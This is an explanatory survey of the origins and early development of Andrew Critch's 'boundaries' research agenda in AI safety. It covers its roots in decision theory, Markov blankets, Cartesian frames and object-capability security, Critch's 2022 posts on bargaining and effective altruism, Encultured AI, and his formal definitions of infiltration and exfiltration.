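# Origins and development of the boundaries and membranes research agenda

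## The ideas in place before July 2022

The boundaries agenda is a small line of research in AI safety. It starts from the observation that a living system has a physical or informational layer that approximately separates its inside from its surroundings by mediating the causal influence between them. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, began the agenda in July 2022 with *«Boundaries», Part 1*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical safety research. Critch (2022) gave cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders as examples of boundaries, and argued that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold. Proponents hoped for a safety target that is easier to state than human values. Nobody has managed to write down everything people care about, but a rule against breaking into bodies, minds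 and territories might be short enough to write down and still exclude the worst outcomes. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who later built the idea into a plan for provably safe AI, argued in a comment that defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings is a much less ambitious aim than satisfying their values. Chris Lakin included the comment in his 2023 *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*.

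Most of the agenda's ideas already existed in 2022, in decision theory, theoretical neuroscience and computer security. A few technical terms recur in all three fields.

### Agents, utilities and blankets

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can usefully be described as choosing among options based on what it observes and what it wants, such as a person, a firm, or a chess program. A utility function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A rational agent in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Replacing every utility $u$ with $au+b$, where $a$ is positive, doesn't change the agent's choices, so a utility of zero has no meaning of its own.

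A utility function also contains no information about where the agent ends and the world begins. To talk about that, one needs a measure of influence. Two quantities $X$ and $Y$ are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity $Z$ if this holds once $Z$ is known:

$$P(X,Y\mid Z)=P(X\mid Z)\,P(Y\mid Z)$$

Mutual information puts a number on the failure of independence. It is the amount, in bits, by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average, one bit being the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Conditional mutual information is the same amount for someone who already knows $Z$:

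$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{x,y,z}P(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y\mid z)}{P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid z)}$$

It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside. The term comes from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing how variables influence each other. In these networks, a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables that directly influence it), its children (the variables it directly influences) and its children's other parents.

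The smallest example is a chain, $E \to B \to V$. $E$ is the weather outside a house, hot or cold with equal probability. $B$ is the temperature of the wall, which matches the weather nine times in ten, and $V$ is the temperature of the room, which matches the wall nine times in ten. Room and weather then agree 82 per cent of the time, and their mutual information is about 0.32 bits, so the room's temperature tells someone inside a little about the weather. Someone who has already felt the wall learns nothing more about the weather from the room, so $I(E;V\mid B)=0$ and the wall is a Markov blanket. If a window is opened, so that on a random half of days the room takes on the temperature outside, the conditional mutual information rises to about 0.11 bits. The wall still mostly separates the room from the weather, but it leaks, as all real boundaries do to some extent, and the conditional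 mutual information measures the size of the leak.

### Where the agent stops

Standard decision theory takes the line between agent and world as given. One lists the available actions, defines a function from actions to outcomes, and looks for the action with the highest score. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call agents of this kind "dualistic" and give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

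Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had been working on alternatives since 2011. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses their label "Cartesian dualist" for an agent that stands apart from its world. It lists what such a model omits: a real agent depends on its environment for resources, and the environment can spy on it, manipulate it or damage it.

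Demski and Garrabrant's second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She can reason about and modify herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Each of these facts makes part of the standard theory fail. The failure most relevant to boundaries concerns choice. Emmy will take only one action, and which one she takes is a fact about the world, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would have happened if she had acted differently.

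The "five-and-ten problem" shows that the difficulty is more than verbal. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. It knows its own program, and it decides by searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds a proof in which $x$ is larger, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". It would then take the five. That would make the first half of the statement true, and the second half too, because in logic a conditional whose if-clause is false counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove that it would. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whenever one can prove that a proof of $P$ would guarantee $P$,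 one can prove $P$. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars. It goes wrong because it treats its own decision as one more fact to deduce.

It is also not obvious where the line around an agent should go, even if one could draw it. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, each might see its decision as controlling one robot or both. Demski and Garrabrant say that the answer depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself".

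In his first post, Critch cited Orseau and Ring's 2012 work and the original 2018 version of *Embedded Agency* as isolated exceptions in a literature on rational agents that otherwise lacked the idea that living systems need and maintain boundaries. Researchers have still not settled the embedding problem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most obvious repair to AIXI, having it predict its own actions along with its observations. Others had usually assumed without proof that this fails, and the paper reports both positive and negative results.

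### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's next attempt left the question of where the line belongs open and built a mathematics for comparing the places one might put it. MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced his series of posts on the subject, which opens with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. The definition is short. Take a set $W$ of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ is a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world in $W$ to each pair. When the sets are finite, this is a table:

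| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| **No umbrella** | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

A Cartesian frame looks like the payoff table of a two-player game, except that the cells hold worlds instead of payoffs. Garrabrant assumes no utilities, and the theory describes only what the agent could do, not what it will or should do.

Garrabrant recovers the agent's inputs and outputs from the pattern of the table, because the frame has no sensors or limbs. An agent can *ensure* a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can *prevent* it if some row contains no such world. It *controls* the fact if it can do both. The agent above controls whether it has an umbrella, but not whether its umbrella matches the weather, because each row has one cell where they match and one where they don't. If the agent can look outside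 before deciding, the table gains two rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny", and the agent then controls whether its umbrella matches the weather. It can also *observe* the rain, meaning that for any two rows there is a row that copies the first when it rains and the second when it does not. If we then add a column in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born, every row contains the same meteor world, so the agent controls nothing. Garrabrant proves that, except in degenerate cases, no agent can both observe and control the same fact.

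The theory's main tool is a way of relating one frame to another. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a version of the theory for philosophers, use the example of a driver who can go by the seaside or by the highway and then discovers a third road through the countryside. A *morphism* from the old frame to the new consists of two maps, one carrying the old agent's options $a$ forward to options $g(a)$ of the new agent, the other carrying the new environment's states $f$ back to states $h(f)$ of the old one. The two must satisfy

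$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$$

where the dot and the star are the two frames' outcome functions. Put in words, translating the road or translating the weather leads to the same result. Using such maps one can say precisely when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company, or when an agent that has made a commitment is a restricted version of its earlier self. (Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces; the interpretation in terms of agency is Garrabrant's.)

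The important change for later work on boundaries is that the line between agent and world becomes one of many that could be drawn on the same set of worlds. As a basis for that work, the theory has two limits. It takes free choice as basic, so it provides no procedure for finding agents in a physical system. It also has only an agent and an environment, which swap places if one transposes the table, with nothing between them that could wear out or let things through. Critch called his notion almost exactly the same as Garrabrant's, except that he wanted to cover living systems that hardly behave like agents, such as a country whose government is internally divided, and to allow boundaries that can bend or become permeable over time.

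### Cells and programs

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, came to the subject from physics and biology, where the separating layer itself needs explaining. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he argued that when the parts of a system influence one another only at short range, whatever lies between two distant parts forms a Markov blanket. He divided the blanket into *sensory* states, which are influenced by external states and influence the inside, and *active* states, which are influenced by internal states and influence the outside. The surface of a cell can be such a blanket. A candle flame has none, because the gas streaming off it destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. Friston claimed more broadly that any system with a blanket will appear to model its surroundings and act to preserve itself, provided its long-run averages settle down. He supported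 this with what he called a heuristic proof and with simulations of a "primordial soup" of interacting particles. *The markov blankets of life* (2018) extended the picture to blankets within blankets, from single cells up to people and parts of their local environment. One step is open to challenge, because a blanket in a Bayesian network belongs to the variables that a modeller has chosen, and it takes further argument to show that a cell has one regardless of how anyone describes it. The candle flame also hints at a difficulty with things that move or exchange matter with their surroundings, which forum writers argued about in 2023.

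Critch's first post did not mention Friston. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Friston and his colleagues had written dozens or hundreds of papers on why living systems need boundaries. He added that researchers in autopoiesis, the study of living things as systems that produce and maintain themselves, had made the same point. Critch accepted the references but replied that his claim was about economics and game theory, which had not incorporated that work. When he published a mathematical definition in October, he compared it with Friston's and Garrabrant's.

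In computer security, engineers build separation on purpose, and the object-capability tradition associated with Mark Miller is a worked-out method for doing so. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) starts with programs written by different people that must cooperate even though some of the programs may be malicious. In an object-capability system, one piece of software (an object) can act on another only if it holds a reference to it, which serves as both address and permission. A program with no reference to a user's files therefore cannot reach them. An object can get a reference in four ways: it can have it from the start, create the other object, receive it from its own creator, or get it from a third party that already holds references to both. Miller also described "membranes", layers of go-between objects that wrap every reference passing through them, so that whoever set up the layer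 can later cut off all access at once. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, states the aim as distributing the access that cooperation needs while limiting the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities. This tradition thus treats crossing a boundary as an ordinary event and has rules about who may permit it. Neither Friston's blankets nor Garrabrant's frames include such rules. Critch's first post did not mention Miller. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* placed him beside Critch and Garrabrant in 2023. It likened what only a given agent can observe to read permission on a file, and what only that agent can control to write permission.

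## July and August 2022: Critch argues that bargaining theory needs boundaries

Critch outlined a four-step plan in the index post, *«Boundaries» Sequence*. He would start with an idea missing from the foundations of game theory, then discuss problems in the effective altruism movement that he traced to this gap, then weaknesses in approaches to AI alignment, and finally existential risk. He planned one post per step because he was surer of some steps than others and wanted readers to be able to dispute them separately. But the third step took two posts, and the index lists none for the fourth. The first post, dated 26 July 2022, is about bargaining.

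### What counts as a boundary

At this stage Critch had only an informal definition and six examples: cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls, national borders, and two social groups that have kept apart for a long time. Nothing solid separates the groups in the last example, and a reader of his next post pointed out that they may just happen not to talk, in which case nobody is maintaining the separation.

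A boundary in this sense has to exist in the world, not just as an arbitrary constraint or a social norm, so where a living system ends isn't purely that system's own opinion. Some norms do maintain separations, however. Critch imagined a man called Alex who wants to hug his boss, in a culture where people don't touch each other without consent. The boss's personal space is a boundary, and Alex is supposed to ask before he crosses it. Critch called the asking a protocol. This is the first appearance in the agenda of a boundary protocol, a rule for when someone may cross a boundary.

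His other two cases concern information. Betty is happy in a romantic relationship and doesn't discuss it at work, which protects the workplace (a kind of living system, in Critch's account) from the details. Cory has violent thoughts about his friend David and keeps them to himself. Either side of this separation can be treated as the inside, since Cory's silence can be described as a boundary around the violent part of his mind or as a boundary around everyone else that keeps the threat out.

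The cases also blur the distinction they are meant to illustrate. The air around Alex's boss does not physically stop anyone, and it works as a boundary only because people observe the norm. Critch had considered calling the sequence "membranes" but kept "boundaries" because of its association with social norms. Others revisited that choice in 2023.

### Why a negotiation needs a place to walk away to

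Critch's argument about bargaining starts from a well-known problem in game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Theorists would like to use equilibria to predict what players will do, but many realistic games have far too many of them.

Two firms decide every month whether to honour an agreement. If both honour it, each earns 3. If both cheat, each earns 1, and if only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single month each firm does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the months go on without end and the firms care enough about the future, honouring the agreement can be an equilibrium, because each firm can threaten to cheat for ever after the first breach. But there is also an equilibrium in which firm B cheats every third month and firm A always honours the agreement. A then averages 2 and B about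 3.7, and A has no better option, since if it ever cheats, B will cheat every month afterwards and leave it with 1. Results called folk theorems show that almost any division of the gains can be stable in this way, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. According to Critch, such results arise in real life because people deal with each other repeatedly and acquire reputations, and because they can talk and make commitments. Game theory then gives little help in predicting or recommending an outcome.

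Bargaining theorists try to narrow things down by writing axioms that a reasonable agreement should satisfy and showing that only one outcome satisfies them all. Critch discussed the two best-known solutions. John Nash's picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains,

$$(u_A-d_A)(u_B-d_B)$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the utilities that A and B get from the agreement, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the utilities they get if there is no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could have hoped for. Both solutions need the pair $(d_A,d_B)$, which is called the disagreement point. Negotiators know each party's half of it as a BATNA, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

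Utility theory can't supply the disagreement point. A utility function has no natural zero, so A's preferences alone don't determine the baseline from which A's gains should be measured. The disagreement point serves as that baseline, and it has to come from facts about the situation.

Those facts may change during the negotiation. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business negotiation, the other party may go to the police and have them arrested instead of just going home. What each side gets outside the negotiation then depends on what happened inside it. Critch cited a 1953 paper in which Nash addressed this problem, three years after publishing his solution. A walk-away price is well defined only if the parties have somewhere safe to go. For many people that place is their home, and Critch argued that norms such as "mind your own business" simplify bargaining outside the home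 because they protect the option of returning there. He proposed that boundaries in general do the same. A party's fallback is whatever it can keep and do behind its boundary, and that fallback stays constant to the extent that the boundary holds.

Critch gave no numbers, but a small example shows how the ability to invade can change a bargain. Suppose A and B can share 10 units if they agree, and each has 2 units to fall back on if they don't. Agreement creates 6 units more than the two fallbacks together, and the Nash solution divides those equally, so each party gets 5. If A can invade B's fallback at no loss to itself and cut it to 0, the surplus rises to 8. A then gets 2 plus 4, and B gets 0 plus 4, so the split is 6 and 4. (The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same figures in both cases.) A doesn't have to invade to get this split, because being able to is enough. If B puts up a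 wall that A can't breach, the split returns to 5 and 5.

In this game A's share is always

$$u_A = 5+\frac{d_A-d_B}{2}$$

so a threat pays whenever carrying it out would hurt B more than it would hurt A. If B can invade as well, both fallbacks fall to 0 and the parties again get 5 each, but a breakdown in the talks now leaves both with nothing.

The fallback in a real case depends on what protection exists before the negotiation begins. Critch would look first for a physical boundary strong enough to retreat behind, and failing that for a convention that protects a weaker one. If there is neither, he would ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew which party each of them would be. If so, he suggested, they may already have reached an "acausal" agreement, which each side arrives at without communicating, by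 working out what the other would accept. But an agreement behind the veil is also a bargain, so it would seem to need a fallback of its own.

War is another hard case. Critch observed that states at war negotiate almost entirely about violations of existing boundaries and where to put new ones. But two states fighting over where their border runs can't use that border as the fallback they both accept.

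### The replies to the first post

LessWrong, the discussion site where the sequence also appeared, featured the post. Ruby announced this in the comments and wrote that people don't often try to add concepts to the axioms of game theory. Critch was more cautious about that part of the post. He labelled it "research ideas" and offered no new axiom or theorem. A mathematical definition of a boundary did not appear until October.

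Kulveit complained that Friston and the autopoiesis researchers already had the idea. This left little in dispute, because Critch had limited his claim to fields such as economics and game theory, and Kulveit had already granted that this way of thinking is less common in most of both. Critch's claim about bargaining therefore needs more testing, and his own references are partly evidence against it. In Nash's 1953 model, each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement point. In the example above, A would commit to the invasion and get 6.

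Critch mentioned a more recent alternative, Adam and Ehud Kalai's "coco" (cooperative-competitive) solution, because someone had just posted about it on LessWrong. It doesn't need a constant fallback. It gives each party half of the largest total they can reach together, then adjusts for how far one could come out ahead of the other in a fight. Half of the total is 5, and A can force a gap of 2 units and gets half of that, so the split is again 6 and 4. Game theorists can therefore handle a fallback that depends on conduct, but these methods reward the party that can do more damage. Neither gives a reason to rule out some threats, and a theory of boundaries might provide one.

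Critch objected to the coco solution for a different reason. It assumes transferable utility, meaning that the parties can pass value between them at a fixed rate. The worked example also assumes this, since every unit that B gives up is worth one unit to A. Critch thought the assumption ran into the old difficulty of comparing one person's utility with another's. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that no such comparison is necessary. The parties only need money or something like it, and stakes small enough that each one's utility rises roughly in proportion to the money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting AI, answered that the stakes are not small in the games that matter most, and gave the example of superintelligent systems deciding what to do with the resources of the universe. Wentworth agreed, but guessed that the method would work under weaker conditions, with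 proportionality needed only for small changes around the agreement, though he said he hadn't looked into it. Kokotajlo wrote that he hoped Wentworth was wrong, and the question stayed open.

Vladimir Nesov, another regular commenter, built on the point that one party can control what the other gets outside the negotiation. He thought this suggested further bargaining inside the fallbacks, and so a hierarchy of bargains. The parties first try to reach an agreement that violates nobody's boundaries. If they can't, they move a step from trade towards conflict and try again from behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. The escalation might continue until the parties can no longer judge how good or bad an outcome is. Nesov's picture makes sense of the war example, in which each lost position becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, but it lacks the single constant fallback that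 Critch wanted boundaries to provide.

Nesov also separated two ways an outcome can be bad for humanity, by violating its boundaries or by containing little of value. A failed attempt to align AI would probably ignore all of humanity's boundaries and produce something worthless. A successful attempt could in theory ignore all of those boundaries and still make the world as good as it could be by human standards, though he thought this almost certainly impossible in practice. The distinction matters for using boundaries as a safety target, because a system that respects them perfectly might still do people little good.

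### Effective altruism and its boundaries

The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* dates Critch's second post to August 2022. The post moves from bargaining to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Critch thought that several of the movement's habits, some good and some harmful, came from a tendency to ignore the boundaries of social systems. He distinguished this tendency from a general readiness to break norms.

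He counted some of the effects as achievements. Most people act only within what he called a "job", the range of affairs they are considered responsible for. Effective altruism had persuaded many of its members to include global poverty in theirs. He also used this idea to give career advice, suggesting that people look for work that they do well and that won't damage them if it goes wrong. Other effects worried him. The movement had begun by breaking down boundaries, and this had left some members without a division between work and private life, and they burned out. Romance and work became entangled, sometimes between people with unequal power. Outsiders found effective altruists abrasive, which Critch interpreted almost literally as friction from one group moving into territory that another regards as its own. He also noticed that many of the movement's favourite thought experiments in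 ethics involve violating someone's boundaries.

Two of his eight trends concern AI directly. Some people who worry about AI hope for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that one person or institution takes alone to make the world safer. Critch objected that any such plan would violate a great many boundaries. He thought boundaries also explained why AI companies resisted the movement's influence. People who joined these companies to make them care more about saving the world often ended up frustrated. Critch suggested that an institution may decline to take charge of the whole world's safety because doing so feels like overstepping. He had found it easier to win people over to a "pivotal process", in which many institutions make the world safer and none has full control.

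Readers offered money as a simpler explanation for the companies' resistance. One wrote that a laboratory that took the warnings seriously would have to give up its business model. Another wrote that redescribing this as unwillingness to cross a boundary teaches us nothing. In principle, evidence could distinguish the two explanations, because companies would readily accept expensive internal precautions if overstepping were the obstacle, but not if money were. Critch had no such evidence, and admitted that he lacked good written sources even for the frustration he was trying to explain.

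Effective altruists choose problems by their importance, how neglected they are, and their tractability, meaning how easily one can make progress on them. Critch suggested replacing "tractability" with "approachability", as a reminder that a social system has boundaries which anyone who wants to help must somehow deal with. He also wanted boundaries to have their own place in the movement's thinking, alongside beliefs and values, though he conceded that he had done little to say what should change as a result.

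The connection with the first post is loose. One reader asked where the membrane was in "work/life balance", and it's hard to find one. Critch described the boundaries that protect a person's private life as "socially reinforced constraints", a month after insisting that by "boundaries" he meant more than constraints or norms. Another reader would have preferred one example worked out in depth and tied back to the game theory. Critch replied that he might write that version someday.

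### Encultured AI

Boundaries had a more practical role in Encultured AI, a for-profit start-up with a public-benefit mission that Critch and Nick Hay announced in a series of posts in August 2022. They wanted to build a virtual environment where researchers inside and outside the company could test AI systems on real users. Some tests would cover topics safety researchers already worked on, such as truthfulness and learning what people prefer. Others would cover topics the founders thought the field had missed, including boundaries, the soft bodies of living things, and the way the concept of health applies to cells, people and communities.

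The founders wanted such tests because researchers often try to limit the harm an AI does by telling it to minimise side effects or to avoid optimising too hard. Encultured AI argued that telling the system to respect boundaries could often make these vague instructions more specific. The founders also believed that the principles for respecting boundaries are simple enough to carry over between species and from small living systems to large ones. If that is right, a benchmark that tests an AI on simple artificial creatures could reveal something about how it would treat people.

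They offered three kinds of support. The biologist Michael Levin had found that opening and closing gap junctions, the channels that connect neighbouring cells, can make genetically cancerous cells behave normally and healthy cells form tumours, without changing the cells' genes. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had traced many mammalian emotions to brain structures that different species share, and the founders interpreted some of these emotions, such as fear, anger, playfulness and separation anxiety, as ways of managing the boundaries between individuals. The founders also cited people who have learned to live among lions or handle bees, but only as illustrations.

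Levin's work is the most striking of these and complicates the idea of respecting a boundary. Cells turned cancerous when their channels to their neighbours closed and recovered when the channels opened, so health depended on letting the right things through. An AI that only avoided crossing boundaries would miss this. A benchmark would have had to test whether a machine could learn one principle and apply it to both cells and people, and none of the evidence shows that it could.

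The founders then needed a product that would attract users who didn't mind taking part in experiments. Encultured AI considered tools for agriculture, partly because governments don't feel threatened when a rival gets better at farming. But such tools would have involved too few people to teach the company much about human values. The founders also considered social media. On 18 August they announced that they would make a video game. They reasoned that if an experimental AI joined the game and spoiled it for everyone, it probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world either. They hoped eventually to challenge leading laboratories to have their systems play in a way that people would endorse. The announcement didn't mention boundaries. One reader objected that an AI which knows it is in a game may behave differently outside it. Another put the chance that the founders would give up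 within a year at about 80 per cent, because making games is so hard.

The game seems never to have been released, and there is no sign of a benchmark on boundaries. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* page, last updated in December 2024, lists four posts by the founders, all about plans. *Andrew Critch*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gives the company's trading name as HealthcareAgents. The company now collects patients' medical records, researches their health questions and helps them prepare for appointments. A reader who noticed the change two years after the announcement asked Critch what had happened to the game, but no explanation appears to have followed.

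In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch explained why he had moved into healthcare. He had come to fear that even if people kept control of the first very capable AI systems, they would gradually hand the economy over to machines, until nothing in it served human needs. He wanted to strengthen industries that exist to look after people, and he described his work on game environments with "caretaking relationships" as an earlier attempt at the same problem. He mentioned boundaries only once in the essay, listing "flexible but functional boundaries" among the features shared by healthy cells, families, businesses and countries.

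## October 2022: a mathematical definition of a boundary

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, published in October 2022, gave the definition that his earlier posts had lacked. It defines a living system by four properties: (a) it is a part of the world; (b) it has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, the viscera, from everything else; (c) the boundary has active features, through which the system influences its surroundings, and passive features, through which the surroundings influence it; and (d) the boundary and viscera together make decisions that maintain all four properties.

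Critch intended to apply the definition to eight known problems in AI alignment, which he discussed in his next post. He also wanted to use it in the argument about bargaining. Most preferences are specific to whoever holds them, but people with different preferences might still agree on whether a boundary has been preserved. He therefore expected the wish to preserve boundaries to have a special role in negotiations.

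### The world in four variables

Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. $W_t$ is the complete state of the world at time $t$, including every detail of the living system, rather than a simplified model of it. Time advances in equal steps for the whole universe at once. Critch recognizes that this leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't think the omission makes the concept useless.

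He then splits each state of the world into four components:

$$W \longleftrightarrow (V,A,P,E)$$

$V$ is the viscera and $E$ is the environment. $A$ is the active boundary, the features that the viscera mainly controls, and $P$ is the passive boundary, the features that the environment mainly controls. The double arrow means that the four components together determine the whole state without duplicating any information. For a person, $V$ might be the state of the brain and organs, $A$ the movements of the hands and tongue, $P$ the signals in the eyes and skin, and $E$ the rest of the universe. The components don't have to occupy separate regions of space, so the definition can cover social boundaries as well as physical ones.

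Each of the four components could influence any of the four one time step later, so there are sixteen possible influences. A perfect boundary lacks four of them. In the table, a prime marks the next time step.

| Influence of | on $V'$ | on $A'$ | on $P'$ | on $E'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Viscera $V$** | allowed | allowed | absent | absent |
| **Active boundary $A$** | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
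| **Passive boundary $P$** | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Environment $E$** | absent | absent | allowed | allowed |

A lamp can affect someone's eyes, and the eyes can then affect the brain, but the lamp can't affect the brain directly. Likewise, a thought can't affect the room directly, but it can move the tongue, which can make a sound. The other two rules concern the boundary itself. People can't change what they see just by wanting to, although they can turn their heads. Nobody else can move their arms for them. All four rules have exceptions in real life; for example, one person can grab another's arm. Critch only required the diagram to hold approximately, and he defined two quantities to measure how far it fails.

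### Infiltration and exfiltration

Infiltration measures influence that gets from the environment into the viscera or the active boundary without going through the boundary. Exfiltration measures influence that gets from the viscera into the environment or the passive boundary in the same way. Both use conditional mutual information:

$$\mathrm{Infil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V',A');\,E\mid V,A,P\big)$$

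$$\mathrm{Exfil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P',E');\,V\mid A,P,E\big)$$

An observer who knows the present state of someone's viscera and boundary can try to predict what the viscera and actions will do next. Infiltration is the number of bits by which also learning the state of the environment would improve that prediction. "Agg" stands for some way of combining the results from all time steps, such as an average, an average that gives later steps less weight, or the maximum. Critch calls the boundary perfect if both quantities are zero.

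Suppose the environment is a fair coin tossed at every step. The passive boundary copies the coin, and one step later the viscera copies the passive boundary. An observer who knows $P$ can predict $V'$ with certainty, so infiltration is 0 even though the viscera ends up with a complete record of the coin.

Now suppose the viscera copies the coin directly, with a 10 per cent chance of error. The observer starts with one full bit of uncertainty about $V'$, and learning how the coin fell reduces this to about 0.47 bits. The infiltration at that step is the difference:

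$$1-\left(0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1}+0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9}\right)\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

If the direct path opens only at every tenth step, infiltration is 0.053 bits with averaging and 0.53 bits with the maximum. Critch left open which to use. The choice matters for safety because a single brief breach can kill someone, but would look negligible when averaged over a long life.

Exfiltration works the same way in the other direction. If a scanner reads a secret bit from someone's brain with a 10 per cent chance of error, exfiltration is again 0.53 bits. If the person says the secret aloud, exfiltration is 0, because the movements of the tongue account for everything the listeners learn. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), a companion post, Garrabrant connected keeping information inside a system with protecting its privacy, and preventing outside features from controlling the inside with protecting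 its free will.

Low infiltration is only part of what people usually mean by safety. For example, a harmful lie produces no infiltration if someone hears it with their own ears. A reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), Lakin's plain-language summary of Critch's mathematics, made this objection, writing that it doesn't help very much to know that an attacker can only get in through the channels one has accounted for. Lakin stressed that people work to reduce leakage. An airborne virus can affect someone in ways they can't prevent, but they would improve their immunity if they could do so easily.

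Critch's measures also differ from the simpler test in the example of the wall and the room, which applied to a single moment. Suppose someone saw a mountain yesterday and has their eyes shut today. Their memory matches the mountain, and nothing in the present state of their skin or eyes explains the match. The viscera and the environment are therefore not independent given the boundary, so the boundary fails as a Markov blanket at that moment. But infiltration is zero, because tomorrow's memory depends on today's memory and not on the mountain. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind Markov blankets to networks without loops or time. A living system and its surroundings constantly affect each other in loops. Critch's version unrolls these loops into arrows from one moment to the next, which is why he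 called a boundary an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket".

Small changes to the coin example reveal weaknesses in the measures. If the coin always lands heads, infiltration is 0 even if the viscera copy the coin directly at every step, because a constant contains no information. The values of the measures therefore depend on which histories of the world one considers possible and how likely one thinks they are.

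It also depends on the length of the time step. In the example of the perfect boundary, the coin reaches the viscera through $P$. If we record the world only at every second step, the coin gets from the environment to the viscera between one record and the next. The earlier record of $V$, $A$ and $P$ contains no information about the coin, so infiltration rises from 0 to 1 bit although the system has not changed. Critch mentioned that later work could add a parameter for the resolution of the time steps, but he didn't think it was crucial. The example suggests that it is, since changing the resolution alone can make a perfect boundary useless.

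### A rule that keeps itself true

A sealed jar leaks very little and is not alive, so Critch needed part (d) of the definition. He calls a function a decision rule if it takes the present viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for the next viscera and action:

$$r(V',A'\mid V,A,P)$$

The decision rule does not take the environment as an input. The true probabilities may depend on the environment, so the rule describes the system but ignores all direct influence from outside. Critch put few other conditions on the rule, which could be a neural network or a procedure that updates the system's beliefs and then picks an action that is good enough.

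"Description error" measures how badly a rule predicts what the system will do at a given step. Critch gave two examples of such a measure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who relies on the rule instead of the true probabilities. The Wasserstein distance is how far one would have to shift probability to turn one prediction into the other. Critch required only that the error be zero exactly when the rule is right, so infiltration is zero if a rule describes the system perfectly at every step.

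With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a rule's average error at any step is the infiltration at that step plus any error from choosing the rule badly. At the leaky step in the coin example, the best available rule gives heads and tails equal chances, and its error is 0.53 bits. A rule that gives heads an 80 per cent chance has an error of 0.85 bits, of which 0.53 comes from infiltration and 0.32 from the poor choice of rule. Infiltration is therefore a lower limit on the error of any description that leaves out the environment.

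Description error doesn't measure how well the system makes decisions. A moth that always flies towards light is easy to describe, but once it burns in a candle flame, the rule describing it no longer applies. Critch therefore called a rule a good fit if its combined error over a whole interval of time is small. For a rule to remain a good fit, the boundary must stay mostly intact, and the system's own choices must not destroy the conditions under which the rule describes it. Following the rule must help keep it accurate, a circularity Critch compared to a fixed point in mathematics. He argued that this circularity is harmless because systems that perpetuate themselves last longer and so become more common, a tendency he called "survival of the survivalists".

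The environment has a matching description, which Critch called a situation rule. It predicts the next perceptions and environment from the present boundary and environment, and it works perfectly only when exfiltration is zero. If the rule continues to fit well, the environment stays hospitable and the system has a niche. Critch connected this with the "jobs" in his August post, and he required both rules to stay roughly valid for the organism to survive.

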